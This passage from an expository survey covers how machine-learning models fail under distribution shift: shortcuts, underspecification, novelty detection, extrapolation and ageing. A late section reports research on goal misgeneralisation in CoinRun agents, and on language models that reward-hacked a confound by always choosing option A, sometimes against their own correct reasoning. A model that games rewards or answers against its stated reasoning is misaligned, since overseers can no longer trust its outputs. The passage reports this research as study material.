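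This matches the general theorem, which states that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curves upward strongly enough, and if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. The model it converges to is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model would do better on the data this model produces when deployed. A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it would itself produce, but under the theorem's conditions it comes close.

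A prediction can have such effects only if someone sees or acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in holding that they occur whenever a prediction concerns people. Still, people usually make predictions in order to act on them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists policing, recommendation and generative models among the areas where these loops arise. In policing, patrols sent to the districts with the most recorded crime will record more crime there.

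Guarantees are still possible under an assumption about how much predictions can change the data. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study a German job centre that predicts which clients will stay unemployed for a long time and sends them to training. If the training works, the clients find jobs and the predictions turn out wrong. The agency wants to know how well a model tested in Bavaria will do in the whole country when people in both places react to it. In the worst case, these reactions make the predictions more accurate in the Bavarian sample and less accurate nationally. Rodemann and colleagues bound the error in this case by assuming that the data change continuously with the predictions. The bound gets looser as the predictions change the outcomes of a larger share of the sample, so the more clients the agency helps, the less it can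 conclude from their records. The result replaces the assumption of identical distribution with a limit on the reaction, but it does not cover a task that was missing from the sample.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A test of performance on old tasks may not measure how well a system will handle new ones. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which separates skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring new skills. Developers can achieve almost any level of skill at one task by writing the solution into the program or supplying enough training examples, so a chess program's strength is a poor guide to how well it would play a new game. Chollet proposed judging a system by how much skill it gains across a range of tasks, relative to its initial knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from that experience. He designed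 a set of puzzles called ARC to test this. Models did badly on them for years before improving sharply.

Sculley and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption "broken beyond repair" for testing generative AI. They want every test item to differ by some minimum amount from every training example, whereas an i.i.d. test set will contain many near-copies of training examples. They also argue that the space of possible texts is so vast that it makes little sense to ask whether two collections have the same distribution. They recommend competitions with a steady supply of new problems. All of them worked at Kaggle, which runs such competitions, though this does not affect the logic of their argument.

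In open domains, training data and test data can't be assumed to come from the same distribution, but i.i.d. sampling is still useful for evaluation. A random sample from a pool of new problems gives a valid estimate of the average score on that pool. Users also ask many familiar questions, so a test made only of unfamiliar ones could underestimate how well a model does in use.

It is also hard to make a test problem unexpected if the same people design the system and the test. The SAIL-ON programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023, put a firewall between the system designers and the test designers. In its tests, described in *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), an agent played a familiar game, such as Monopoly or Angry Birds, until the evaluators changed something without notice. They sorted the changes into eight types,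 which the paper illustrates with chess. The board may gain extra columns, or a capture may also remove the capturing piece. One score divided the agent's performance after the change by a standard agent's performance before it. If the standard agent wins 80% of its games before the change and the new agent wins 60% after it, the score is 0.75.

How well an agent recovered did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change, and being able to describe the change did little to help it adapt. Some agents that could not adapt were unaffected because their method didn't rely on the detail that had changed. The programme also found no clear way to tell in advance how difficult a task would be. This limits what anyone can infer from the scores, since good results on eight types of surprise do not bound the error on a ninth. Evaluators had also thought of every change themselves. The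 firewall hid these changes from the designers, but an open domain can bring changes that nobody has thought of.

### Sampling tasks instead of examples

One response to the argument is to define a distribution over tasks and sample from it. Researchers in *meta-learning*, who train systems on many tasks so that they can learn new ones quickly, usually do this. The guarantee then applies to tasks instead of examples. If an evaluator independently draws 100 tasks and scores a finished system between 0 and 1 on each, the average is within 0.14 of the expected score with 95% confidence. More examples from each task will not reduce this margin, because the sample size is the number of tasks.

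This proposal is practical because a company that logs user requests can draw a random sample from last month's log, and that sample comes from a real distribution over tasks.

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, reply that training on a distribution of tasks only moves the i.i.d. assumption from individual examples to tasks. Someone still has to specify that distribution, and the guarantee does not cover kinds of task left out of it. The paper adds that after enough tasks from a fixed distribution, the best possible agent would already have learned every skill it needs. When it met a "new" task, it would identify which familiar task it was and apply the solution it already had. The training objective does not reward the ability to learn something unlike previous tasks.

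The request log has the same gap because it covers only past requests, and users change what they ask for as they learn what an assistant can do. Goyal and Bengio point out that there is almost no reason to expect success on a new task unless it shares some structure with the old ones.

But Lehman and colleagues describe what the objective rewards, and a trained system may be able to do more. They regard in-context learning as a form of meta-learning that emerged without anyone designing it, and they accept that very broad training data have made language models useful in many open-world situations. Sampling tasks is therefore good practice and may produce systems that cope with new tasks, but its guarantee covers only tasks from the distribution sampled.

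### A probability for every event

A Bayesian would question whether any event lacks a probability. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the world, and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. If it does not know which tasks it will meet, it can assign probabilities to those too. The economist Milton Friedman similarly thought we may treat people as if they had a numerical probability for every conceivable event.

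Friedman was rejecting a distinction Frank Knight drew in 1921. Knight used *risk* for cases where the probabilities can be measured and *uncertainty*, now called *Knightian uncertainty*, for cases where they cannot. Lehman and colleagues argue that machine learning has formal tools for risk and almost none for Knightian uncertainty. They borrow an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Nobody could have assigned a probability to the invention of the wheel before it happened, because anyone able to describe the event would already have invented the wheel.

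They also discuss an unfamiliar mushroom whose cap is similar in size and thickness to those of edible kinds. A network trained on known mushrooms will probably classify it as edible, while a sensible forager would leave it alone. A Bayesian can justify the forager's choice. If she thinks unfamiliar species are sometimes deadly, the expected loss from eating the mushroom is high, so she should leave it. But this works only because her hypotheses already include that possibility.

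The harder case is one in which the true hypothesis is missing. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time and that it lands heads 90% of the time, and gives them equal probability. In fact it lands heads 60% of the time. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the odds in favour of the 90% hypothesis are

(0.9/0.2)^60 × (0.1/0.8)^40 ≈ 1,200 to 1.

The agent will now pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and lose 20 cents per ticket on average. More flips do not help, and after 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the odds are greater than 10^30 to 1.

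If an agent betting on coin flips has a hypothesis class that omits the coin's true bias, the class can be widened to include every possible bias. But if the person flipping the coin sees the agent's bets and responds to them, the truth is still outside the class. The agent could reserve some probability for "something else", but that hypothesis makes no predictions, so the agent can't update its probability on evidence in the usual way or use it to choose an action. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that an agent in the real world can't avoid this problem, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no class the agent could compute with will contain a full description of the world.

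Aryal and colleagues test an alternative called *infra-Bayesianism*. The agent holds a set of probability models without assigning them weights, and it values each action by its expected result under the worst model in the set. If the set contained every bias between 20% and 90%, an agent that had seen no flips would pay at most 20 cents for the ticket. It would avoid the bad purchase at 80 cents, but it would also refuse a good one at 50. They built the first working version, for simple decision problems with finitely many outcomes. In an environment designed to contain Knightian uncertainty, it had better worst-case results than standard agents. This is a proof of concept, and someone must still choose the set, even though the real world may be worse than anything in it.

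Lehman and colleagues look for a model in biological evolution, which assigns no probabilities at all. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships and thrived there, though nothing had prepared them for North America. Lehman and colleagues attribute such robustness to four features of evolution:

- It selects for survival over very long periods.
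- It keeps producing many different ways of living.
- Each species' adaptations create new problems for the others.
- It can revise any part of an organism, including how the organism learns.

This approach is called *diversify-and-filter*. It contrasts with *anticipate-and-train*, the usual method in machine learning, in which developers collect every situation they can think of, train one system on them and release it.

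Evolution looks better in this comparison than it should, because we notice the species that spread and not those that died in the ballast tanks. Lehman and colleagues mention that trilobites survived for more than 200 million years and then went extinct. Filtering also protects a population by letting some of its members die, and a hospital cannot deploy a hundred diagnostic models and keep the ones whose patients survive. It could filter them in a simulation, but the simulation would contain only what its designers anticipated. Lehman and colleagues do not recommend existing evolutionary algorithms, most of which search for a single best solution in a fixed environment, and they know of no work that has tackled Knightian uncertainty directly with open-ended search. Their argument that the gap exists is stronger than their argument that evolution shows how to close it.

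### Guarantees for any sequence

*Online learning* has guarantees that do not assume the data are i.i.d. or come from any distribution. In each of T rounds, a learner assigns N fixed predictors weights that sum to 1. It then observes each predictor's loss for that round, a number from 0 to 1, and its own loss is the weighted average of these losses. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any single predictor.

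The standard method gives predictor i a weight proportional to e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is its total loss so far and η is a positive number that controls how quickly the learner abandons predictors that do badly. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) traces it to Vovk and to Littlestone and Warmuth. The proof follows the sum of the terms e^(−ηLᵢ) over all predictors. The sum starts at N, and after T rounds it is at least e^(−ηL\*), the term for the best predictor, whose total loss is L\*. In a round in which the learner loses ℓ, the sum shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous size. If L is the learner's total loss, it follows that −ηL\* ≤ ln N − ηL + Tη²/8, and therefore

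L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The factor η²/8 comes from the same lemma that underlies Hoeffding's inequality. Here the lemma applies to the spread of losses across the learner's own weights, so the proof needs no randomness in the world. With η = √(8 ln N / T), the two terms are equal and the bound becomes

√( (T/2) ln N ).

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove this in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it. With N = 1,000 predictors and T = 10,000 rounds, ln N is about 6.9, η is about 0.074, and each term of the bound is about 93. The regret is at most 186 in total, or less than 0.02 per round, even if an opponent chooses every outcome. Choosing this η requires knowing T in advance. For a learner that doesn't know T, Chernov (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N), about 263 here, in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction,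 Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*.

These guarantees limit only how much more the learner loses than the best of the N predictors. Here that margin is at most 186, so the learner may lose up to 686 if the best predictor loses 500, and up to 9,186 if it loses 9,000. Suppose the 1,000 predictors are all insect classifiers that know the same 54 taxa, and the next 10,000 specimens all belong to other species. The learner and all the classifiers are then wrong every time, so the learner's regret is zero. The learner must also find out the losses after every round, but in a survey of streams nobody supplies the correct names.

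A stricter comparison lets the competitor switch from one predictor to another as conditions change. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives regret bounds that grow, apart from logarithmic factors, as √((C + 1)T), where C is the number of switches and T is the number of rounds. With few switches, the regret per round still goes to zero as T grows. The bound guarantees nothing if the best predictor changes almost every round, because it is then as large as the maximum possible total loss.

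The comparison also treats the outcomes as fixed, which is misleading when they depend on the learner's predictions. On the road where each minute of forecast delay reduces the real delay by a minute, the retrained forecasts alternate between 30 and 0 minutes, so the real delays alternate between 0 and 30. A constant forecast of 15 minutes is wrong by 15 minutes every day on that record, but it would have been exactly right if the developers had published it, because the real delay would then have been 15 minutes.

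## How models with fixed parameters fail under shift

Unlike online learners, most models in use do not adjust after each round. People call these models "fixed", but the word can refer to four things, which lead to different failures.

### Four things that can be fixed

Suppose the insect classifier is a neural network. Its weights stop changing when training ends. It applies the same layers, and so the same amount of arithmetic, to every photograph, however hard the specimen is to identify. Its only possible outputs are the 54 taxa. Its hypothesis class, the set of functions it could compute with different weights, is also fixed.

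| What is fixed | Failure that can follow | What frees it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model keeps applying a rule that is out of date, or that was wrong from the start | Further training, at the risk of erasing earlier abilities |
| Architecture and computation per step | The task takes more steps than the network has | More steps, for example by writing out intermediate results |
| Set of possible outputs | An input from a new category gets the name of an old one | An "unknown" option, or answers in free text |
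| Hypothesis class | No setting of the weights matches the true relation on distant inputs | Extra parameters, or a different kind of function |

One of these can change while the others stay fixed. Retraining the classifier every night changes its weights but still leaves it with 54 outputs. A language model with fixed weights can vary how much computation it does, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs all its layers for each token. Suppose a network can follow one link in a chain of clues per layer. With 30 layers, it would fail on a chain of 50 links if it had to answer immediately, but it could succeed by writing down its progress and continuing from there. A language model can also name an insect that nobody listed in advance, though the name may be wrong.

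In many failures, the hypothesis class already contains a function that would work after the shift, but training selected a different one, and the model cannot switch because its weights are fixed. A richer class would not help in these cases.

### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a rule based on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, so it predicted the label well in the training photographs, but it would be missing from a photograph of a lesion that no doctor had assessed yet.

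A small calculation shows why training favours such cues. Suppose there are two equally common labels. A true feature indicates the right label 90% of the time everywhere, while a cue does so 95% of the time in training and 10% of the time in use. Suppose also that, for each label, the two make their errors independently. When they agree, the classifier has nothing to decide. In training, they disagree in two ways:

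- The cue is right and the feature wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases.
- The feature is right and the cue wrong in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of cases.

The cue is therefore right in 9.5/14, or 68%, of the disagreements, and the best classifier for the training distribution always follows it. Its accuracy therefore matches the cue's, falling from 95% in training to 10% in use. A classifier that used only the true feature would score 90% in both settings, but an engineer comparing the two on a held-out test set from the training source would reject it for scoring five points lower. More data from that source would only confirm the choice. Reweighting the inputs would not help, because this is a concept shift.

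The damage depends on how good the other evidence is. If there is a second true feature, also right 90% of the time and independent of the first, the best classifier follows the two features when they agree and the cue when they disagree. Its accuracy is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.95 = 98.1% in training and 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.10 = 82.8% in use. Large models may therefore have fewer shortcut failures, because they extract more features from each input, but they can also pick up subtler cues.

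Recent large models still learn shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about real images and found that even the strongest often relied on spurious cues. Extra training on synthetic examples reduced the models' reliance on kinds of cues absent from that training, but lowered their overall performance. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on associations between a text's grammatical form and its subject area. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because outsiders cannot check whether those models saw the relevant training data. It did not cover reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

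A correlation in the training data does not always produce a shortcut. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that could search the web or run code. In one experiment, some of the factual questions used in training contained a marker associated with search. When this marker later appeared in maths problems, the agents made many needless searches. In the reverse experiment, a marker associated with code appeared in maths questions during training, but it caused almost no needless use of code on a standard set of factual questions. The two training sets were equally unbalanced, so the imbalance alone cannot explain the difference.

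### Models that differ only after a shift

Ink beats the true features on the training data, so a well-trained classifier should use it. In other cases the training data do not favour any of the candidate rules. Suppose two measurements, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in training, and both equal the label. The prediction

w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

is then perfect for every value of w. If a later input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the prediction is w, which could be any number. The training data contain no information about w, so incidental details such as the random starting weights determine it.

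D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. To measure how much such models differ after a shift, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random elements of training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

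D'Amour and colleagues also used different random seeds to train ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In the two versions they compared closely, confidence matched accuracy almost equally well on the four types of camera in the training data. How well it matched differed markedly on a fifth type, so the reliability of the model's confidence at a hospital with that camera would depend on the seed.

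Retraining a model with several seeds can reveal underspecification, but it is a poor test for shortcuts like the ink, because every copy should learn the same shortcut. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Broad pretraining did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on 30 copies of a larger network that all started from the same weights, pretrained on 300 million images. The standard deviation across the copies was lower than for ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures, at 0.8 points, but higher on pictures with reduced contrast, at 1.9 points compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

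Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found the same pattern in a speech recogniser built on a language model with two billion parameters. They adapted it six times to 460 hours of clean speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out clean recordings from LibriSpeech, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest error on Common Voice. With an eight-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the largest differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points, respectively. Adding more varied recordings reduced the seed's effect on the differences in error between groups of speakers, but did not eliminate it.

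Scale may help by making models trained with different random seeds more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions diverged during training and then became more alike again late in training, while smaller models' predictions never did. Agreement was weakest on rare words. But they measured the similarity of next-token predictions, and two models that agree on ordinary text can still differ after a shift.

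### Missing features

The insect classifier's fixed list of outputs is hard to repair by adding a 55th, "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) points out that deep networks, like many older methods, are designed for a closed set of categories, and that rejecting low-confidence predictions helps only somewhat. The weights are part of the difficulty, because training creates features for telling the known classes apart, and those features may not show that something is new.

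The last layer of a typical classifier gives each class k a score,

ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ,

where zⱼ is the activation of feature j and wⱼₖ is a weight. A simple and fairly successful way to detect new categories is to reject an image if its highest class score is low. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that this works mainly because new objects lack familiar features, and not because the network detects anything new about them. If the network has never seen an elephant, it does not react to the trunk and tusks as unfamiliar parts. The elephant's head simply fails to activate the features that a known animal's head would.

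In one of their tests, with six known and four new classes, images of known classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, and images of new classes about 6. In another, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and gave it 857 images of seven other kinds. To find the features that respond to an object rather than its background, they blurred only the object and recorded which activations changed. Of these features, the ones that raise the object's class score accounted for virtually all the variation in the novelty score. In the image scored as most novel, weaker activation of these features lowered the top class score by 6.2, and all other features together lowered it by 1.3. The blurring left each object's outline intact, so the test may have missed features that respond to outlines.

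A detector of this kind makes predictable errors. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich gives the example of an elephant with wings, which a classifier trained to recognize elephants would still label an elephant because the wings don't affect its elephant score. The detector may also treat a known object as new if the object is partly hidden.

His talk also gives results for several detection methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with 80 classes treated as known and 20 as new. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random picture from a new class as more novel than a random one from a known class, so guessing scores 0.5.

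| Novelty score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest class score | 0.72 |
| Uncertainty of the predicted probabilities (entropy) | 0.68 |
| Isolation forest | 0.51 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.44 |

Isolation forest and local outlier factor look for points that lie far from the others, and here they did no better than guessing. In a related experiment, training had pulled the known classes outwards into separate clusters, while most new images stayed near the centre of the feature space. Using the highest class score to detect new categories achieved between 0.73 and 0.91 on other benchmarks. New categories that closely resemble known ones are the hardest to detect, because the network often assigns them to a known class with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". Such categories will be common in a stream survey, since many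 of the missing insects are close relatives of the 54 known taxa.

Dietterich expects models trained on very broad data to do better. Even if the training data contains no Onewheels (one-wheeled electric boards), such a model should have features that distinguish them from known vehicles. In his talk, he reports similar results for vision transformers, but all the experiments use classifiers with a fixed list of classes. A model that answers in free text has no fixed list of class scores to compare, and it is still unclear how well the familiarity hypothesis describes such models.

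### Straight lines far from the data

Some failures come from the hypothesis class. Each unit in a *ReLU network* computes max(0, wx + b), which is zero on one side of a switching point and a sloping straight line on the other. Adding these units together gives a graph made of straight pieces that can bend only at the switching points.

Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the training inputs lie between 0 and 3. The small network

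f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

is exactly right at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and never wrong by more than 0.25 in between. Its last unit switches at 2, so from there on it computes 5x − 6. At x = 10 it outputs 44 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it outputs 494 instead of 10,000. More units would improve the fit inside the training range, but any finite number of units has a last switching point, so no ReLU network matches x² everywhere.

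In principle, a ReLU network could place its last bend far outside the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves, however, that when gradient descent, the usual training method, fits a two-layer ReLU network, the predictions quickly become almost linear outside the training range in any direction from the origin. These networks can therefore extrapolate linear relations well, given varied enough training data, but not most other relations.

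In a classifier, the class scores also become straight lines far from the data, and the gap between the highest score and the rest usually keeps growing, which pushes the stated confidence towards 100%. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) credits Hein and colleagues with showing this. In its experiment, a network using GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, diverged in both directions. A single GELU unit approaches zero in one direction and a rising line in the other, but units with positive and negative input weights rise in opposite directions, which probably explains the result.

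A different hypothesis class can avoid the problem. Symbolic regression searches through formulas, including x². In *TabularMath* (2026), the symbolic regression program PySR had to predict answers that were nearly all larger than any in its training data. Its accuracy was 76.5% when the main inputs were within their training ranges and 69.8% when they were not. Most of the inputs had shifted only mildly, so the result is little evidence of how PySR would perform on inputs far outside those ranges.

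The two-layer theorem does not apply directly to large language models. Transformers rescale their activations between layers, and they receive text as tokens, so distance from the training data has no simple numerical meaning. A text can also be new because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) reports that language models reproduced the behaviour of a simple resistive circuit but failed on a circuit whose diode made its response nonlinear. The paper predicts that such failures will persist regardless of scaling or prompting, but one circuit experiment is far too little evidence for that.

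### Ageing

A model with fixed weights can also become less accurate over time. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how a model's error changes with its age, defined as the time since its last training. They tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets, giving 128 pairs. For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training a model on one year of data and having it make predictions for a later period. They divided the model's mean squared error in that period by its error at the time of training. They observed degradation over time in 91% of the pairs.

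The 91% is the share of the 128 model-dataset pairs that got worse, and it doesn't measure how much worse they got. The models were a linear regression, two methods based on decision trees, and a simple neural network, so none was a large model. The 32 datasets cover only four fields: flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in one city. Flights and shares account for 26 of them.

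As they aged, some models' errors grew slowly, while other models stayed accurate for a year and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error barely changed but the spread of errors widened, which a check of the average would miss. On one dataset, a neural network deteriorated after a year while a linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate.

A fixed model's expected error depends only on its weights and the distribution of its data, so if that error rises, the distribution must have changed. Vela and colleagues conclude that changes in the data cannot fully explain ageing, which cannot be right if taken literally. Their results support the weaker claim that the visible size of a change does not predict how much a model's error will rise, because one model may depend on a relation that has changed while another does not. Monitoring the inputs therefore cannot replace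 checking predictions against fresh labels.

There is less direct evidence for large models. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* describes models trained on radiology reports from 2017 and tested on reports from 2018 to 2022. The patients, the reports and the software all changed over that period. One model with a billion parameters, trained in the ordinary way, scored an average of 0.615 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across 90-day windows. Its performance varied over time, but without a score for 2017 we can't tell whether it declined.

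*Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* reports that accuracy changed over one month by −5.2 points for ChatGPT-5.2, −4.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and +8.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the changes was statistically significant. The study used the same images both times, so it measured how consistent the models' answers were, not whether the models had become outdated. Still, a language model's weights cannot contain facts that arose after its training, however large the model is.

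### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

Under shift, a system can keep its skills but use them for the wrong purpose. This can happen in *reinforcement learning*, where training makes a program, called an agent, more likely to choose actions that earn rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. In training, the coin was always at the right end.

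When Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent performs capably after a shift but appears to pursue something other than the intended objective. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not distinguish them. The ResNet-50 copies diverged, but this result was consistent across random seeds, which suggests that the architecture and training method favour going right.

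Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level were enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A similar agent, trained to reach cheese in the corner of a maze, kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region in training. Designers also have to know which features to vary, because CoinRun's levels already differed in layout and the agent still didn't learn to seek the coin.

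Ordinary training can leave such a fault in place because it maximises average reward. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the average reward available. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead proposes minimising the largest *regret* in any level, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. A rare level in which the agent misses the coin then matters as much as a common one. The paper proves that this prevents goal misgeneralisation under idealised training. In experiments, current methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. The approach needs a training environment that can produce levels that expose the fault.

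Another remedy is to let the weights keep changing. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that continued to learn in the test levels, where it received no information about reward, and went for the coin.

The behaviour of such agents is often predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in new combinations. A single score for each object correctly predicted, in about 90% of held-out test pairs, which object an agent would reach more often. Goals from the first stage of training still influenced behaviour after a second stage with a different goal. Shape usually mattered more than colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, though, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it is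 risky to assume that such a preference holds in other settings.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a version of the coin problem for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but always choosing A earned as much reward as solving the problems. On 135 test problems with the answers in random positions, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and its accuracy was 31%, compared with 82% without the confound.

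Some models could still solve the problems, and their written reasoning reached the correct number, but they chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, this happened in about 66% of cases according to another language model acting as judge, but in only 19% according to a simple check of the final number in the reasoning, so the exact rate is uncertain. The bias toward A also spread to other subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 77% of 50 general-knowledge questions, compared with 27% after training on shuffled answers.

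The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models largely resisted the shortcut, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not, so size alone does not determine whether a model is vulnerable. All of these models are much smaller than today's leading ones, and real training data rarely contain such a perfect confound. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers repaired some models, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

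## Compositional generalisation and the conditions for it

In training, the CoinRun agent encountered coins and crossed the middle of many levels, but it never encountered a coin in the middle of a level. Many situations in an open domain are likewise new combinations of familiar parts. *Compositional generalisation* is correct behaviour on such combinations.

### Definition and close relatives

Suppose each example is a combination z = (z₁, …, z_k). The parts may be values of factors, such as a colour and a shape, or operations that a program applies in order. A model generalises compositionally if it is right on test combinations that meet two conditions:

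- The training and test distributions have disjoint supports, so no test combination can occur in training.
- Every part of a test combination occurs in some training combination.

Red circles meet both conditions for a model trained on red squares and blue circles. The combination never appeared in training, so this is a case of support mismatch, which importance weighting cannot correct. The model may still generalise, because it has seen both red shapes and circles, as long as the parts work the same way in new combinations as in old ones.

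*Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) follows Hupkes and colleagues in defining *systematicity* as the ability to recombine known parts by known rules. *Productivity* is the ability to handle combinations longer or deeper than any in training, such as a four-step program after training on three steps. Whether such a program meets the second condition depends on what counts as a part, because each operation is familiar but the model has never carried out a fourth step.

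*Extrapolation* to unseen values of a single factor is a different problem. If training contains only small and medium hearts, a large heart has a size that never occurred in training, so no recombination of the training examples will produce it.

### Counting combinations

Suppose a restaurant serves five courses with ten options each, which makes 10⁵ = 100,000 possible meals. If the bill is a cover charge plus a price for each course, then

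bill = c + a₁(z₁) + a₂(z₂) + a₃(z₃) + a₄(z₄) + a₅(z₅).

This function has 51 parameters, but the bills do not determine all of them, because adding a euro to the price of every starter and taking one off the cover charge leaves every bill the same. Setting the price of the first option in each course to zero removes the ambiguity and leaves 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 free parameters. One bill for the first option in every course, and 45 more that each differ from it in one course, are enough to calculate all 46 parameters and therefore the other 99,954 bills.

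Now suppose the restaurant sets a separate price for each pairing of main course and dessert. The number of free parameters rises only to 127, but the training bills must now cover all 100 pairs. The price of lamb with sorbet affects only bills that include both. If no training bill does, any price for that pair fits the data, even if the customer has seen each dish many times in other meals.

With richer interactions the saving disappears:

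| Largest group of courses that can interact | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| None (additive) | 46 |
| Two | 856 |
| Three | 8,146 |
| Four | 40,951 |
| Five | 100,000 |

The learner also needs an inductive bias toward the simpler functions, because many non-additive price lists fit the 46 bills equally well.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, apply similar reasoning to the activations inside an image classifier. They consider two factors, such as colour and shape, with the same number of values each, and assume that the activations for a red square are the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". If these vectors are also sufficiently independent, two training combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that classifies every other combination correctly. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations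 would cover the remaining 80. But the 20 must link all the values together. If colours 1 to 5 appear only with shapes 1 to 5, and colours 6 to 10 only with shapes 6 to 10, the data do not determine how the two blocks relate.

The weak point is the assumption that the activations are additive. Uselis and colleagues trained networks from scratch and found strongly additive activations only when training included about three quarters or more of all combinations, so at most about a quarter could be left out.

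### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The dispute over whether neural networks can recombine parts is older than deep learning. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks. They began by observing that human thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

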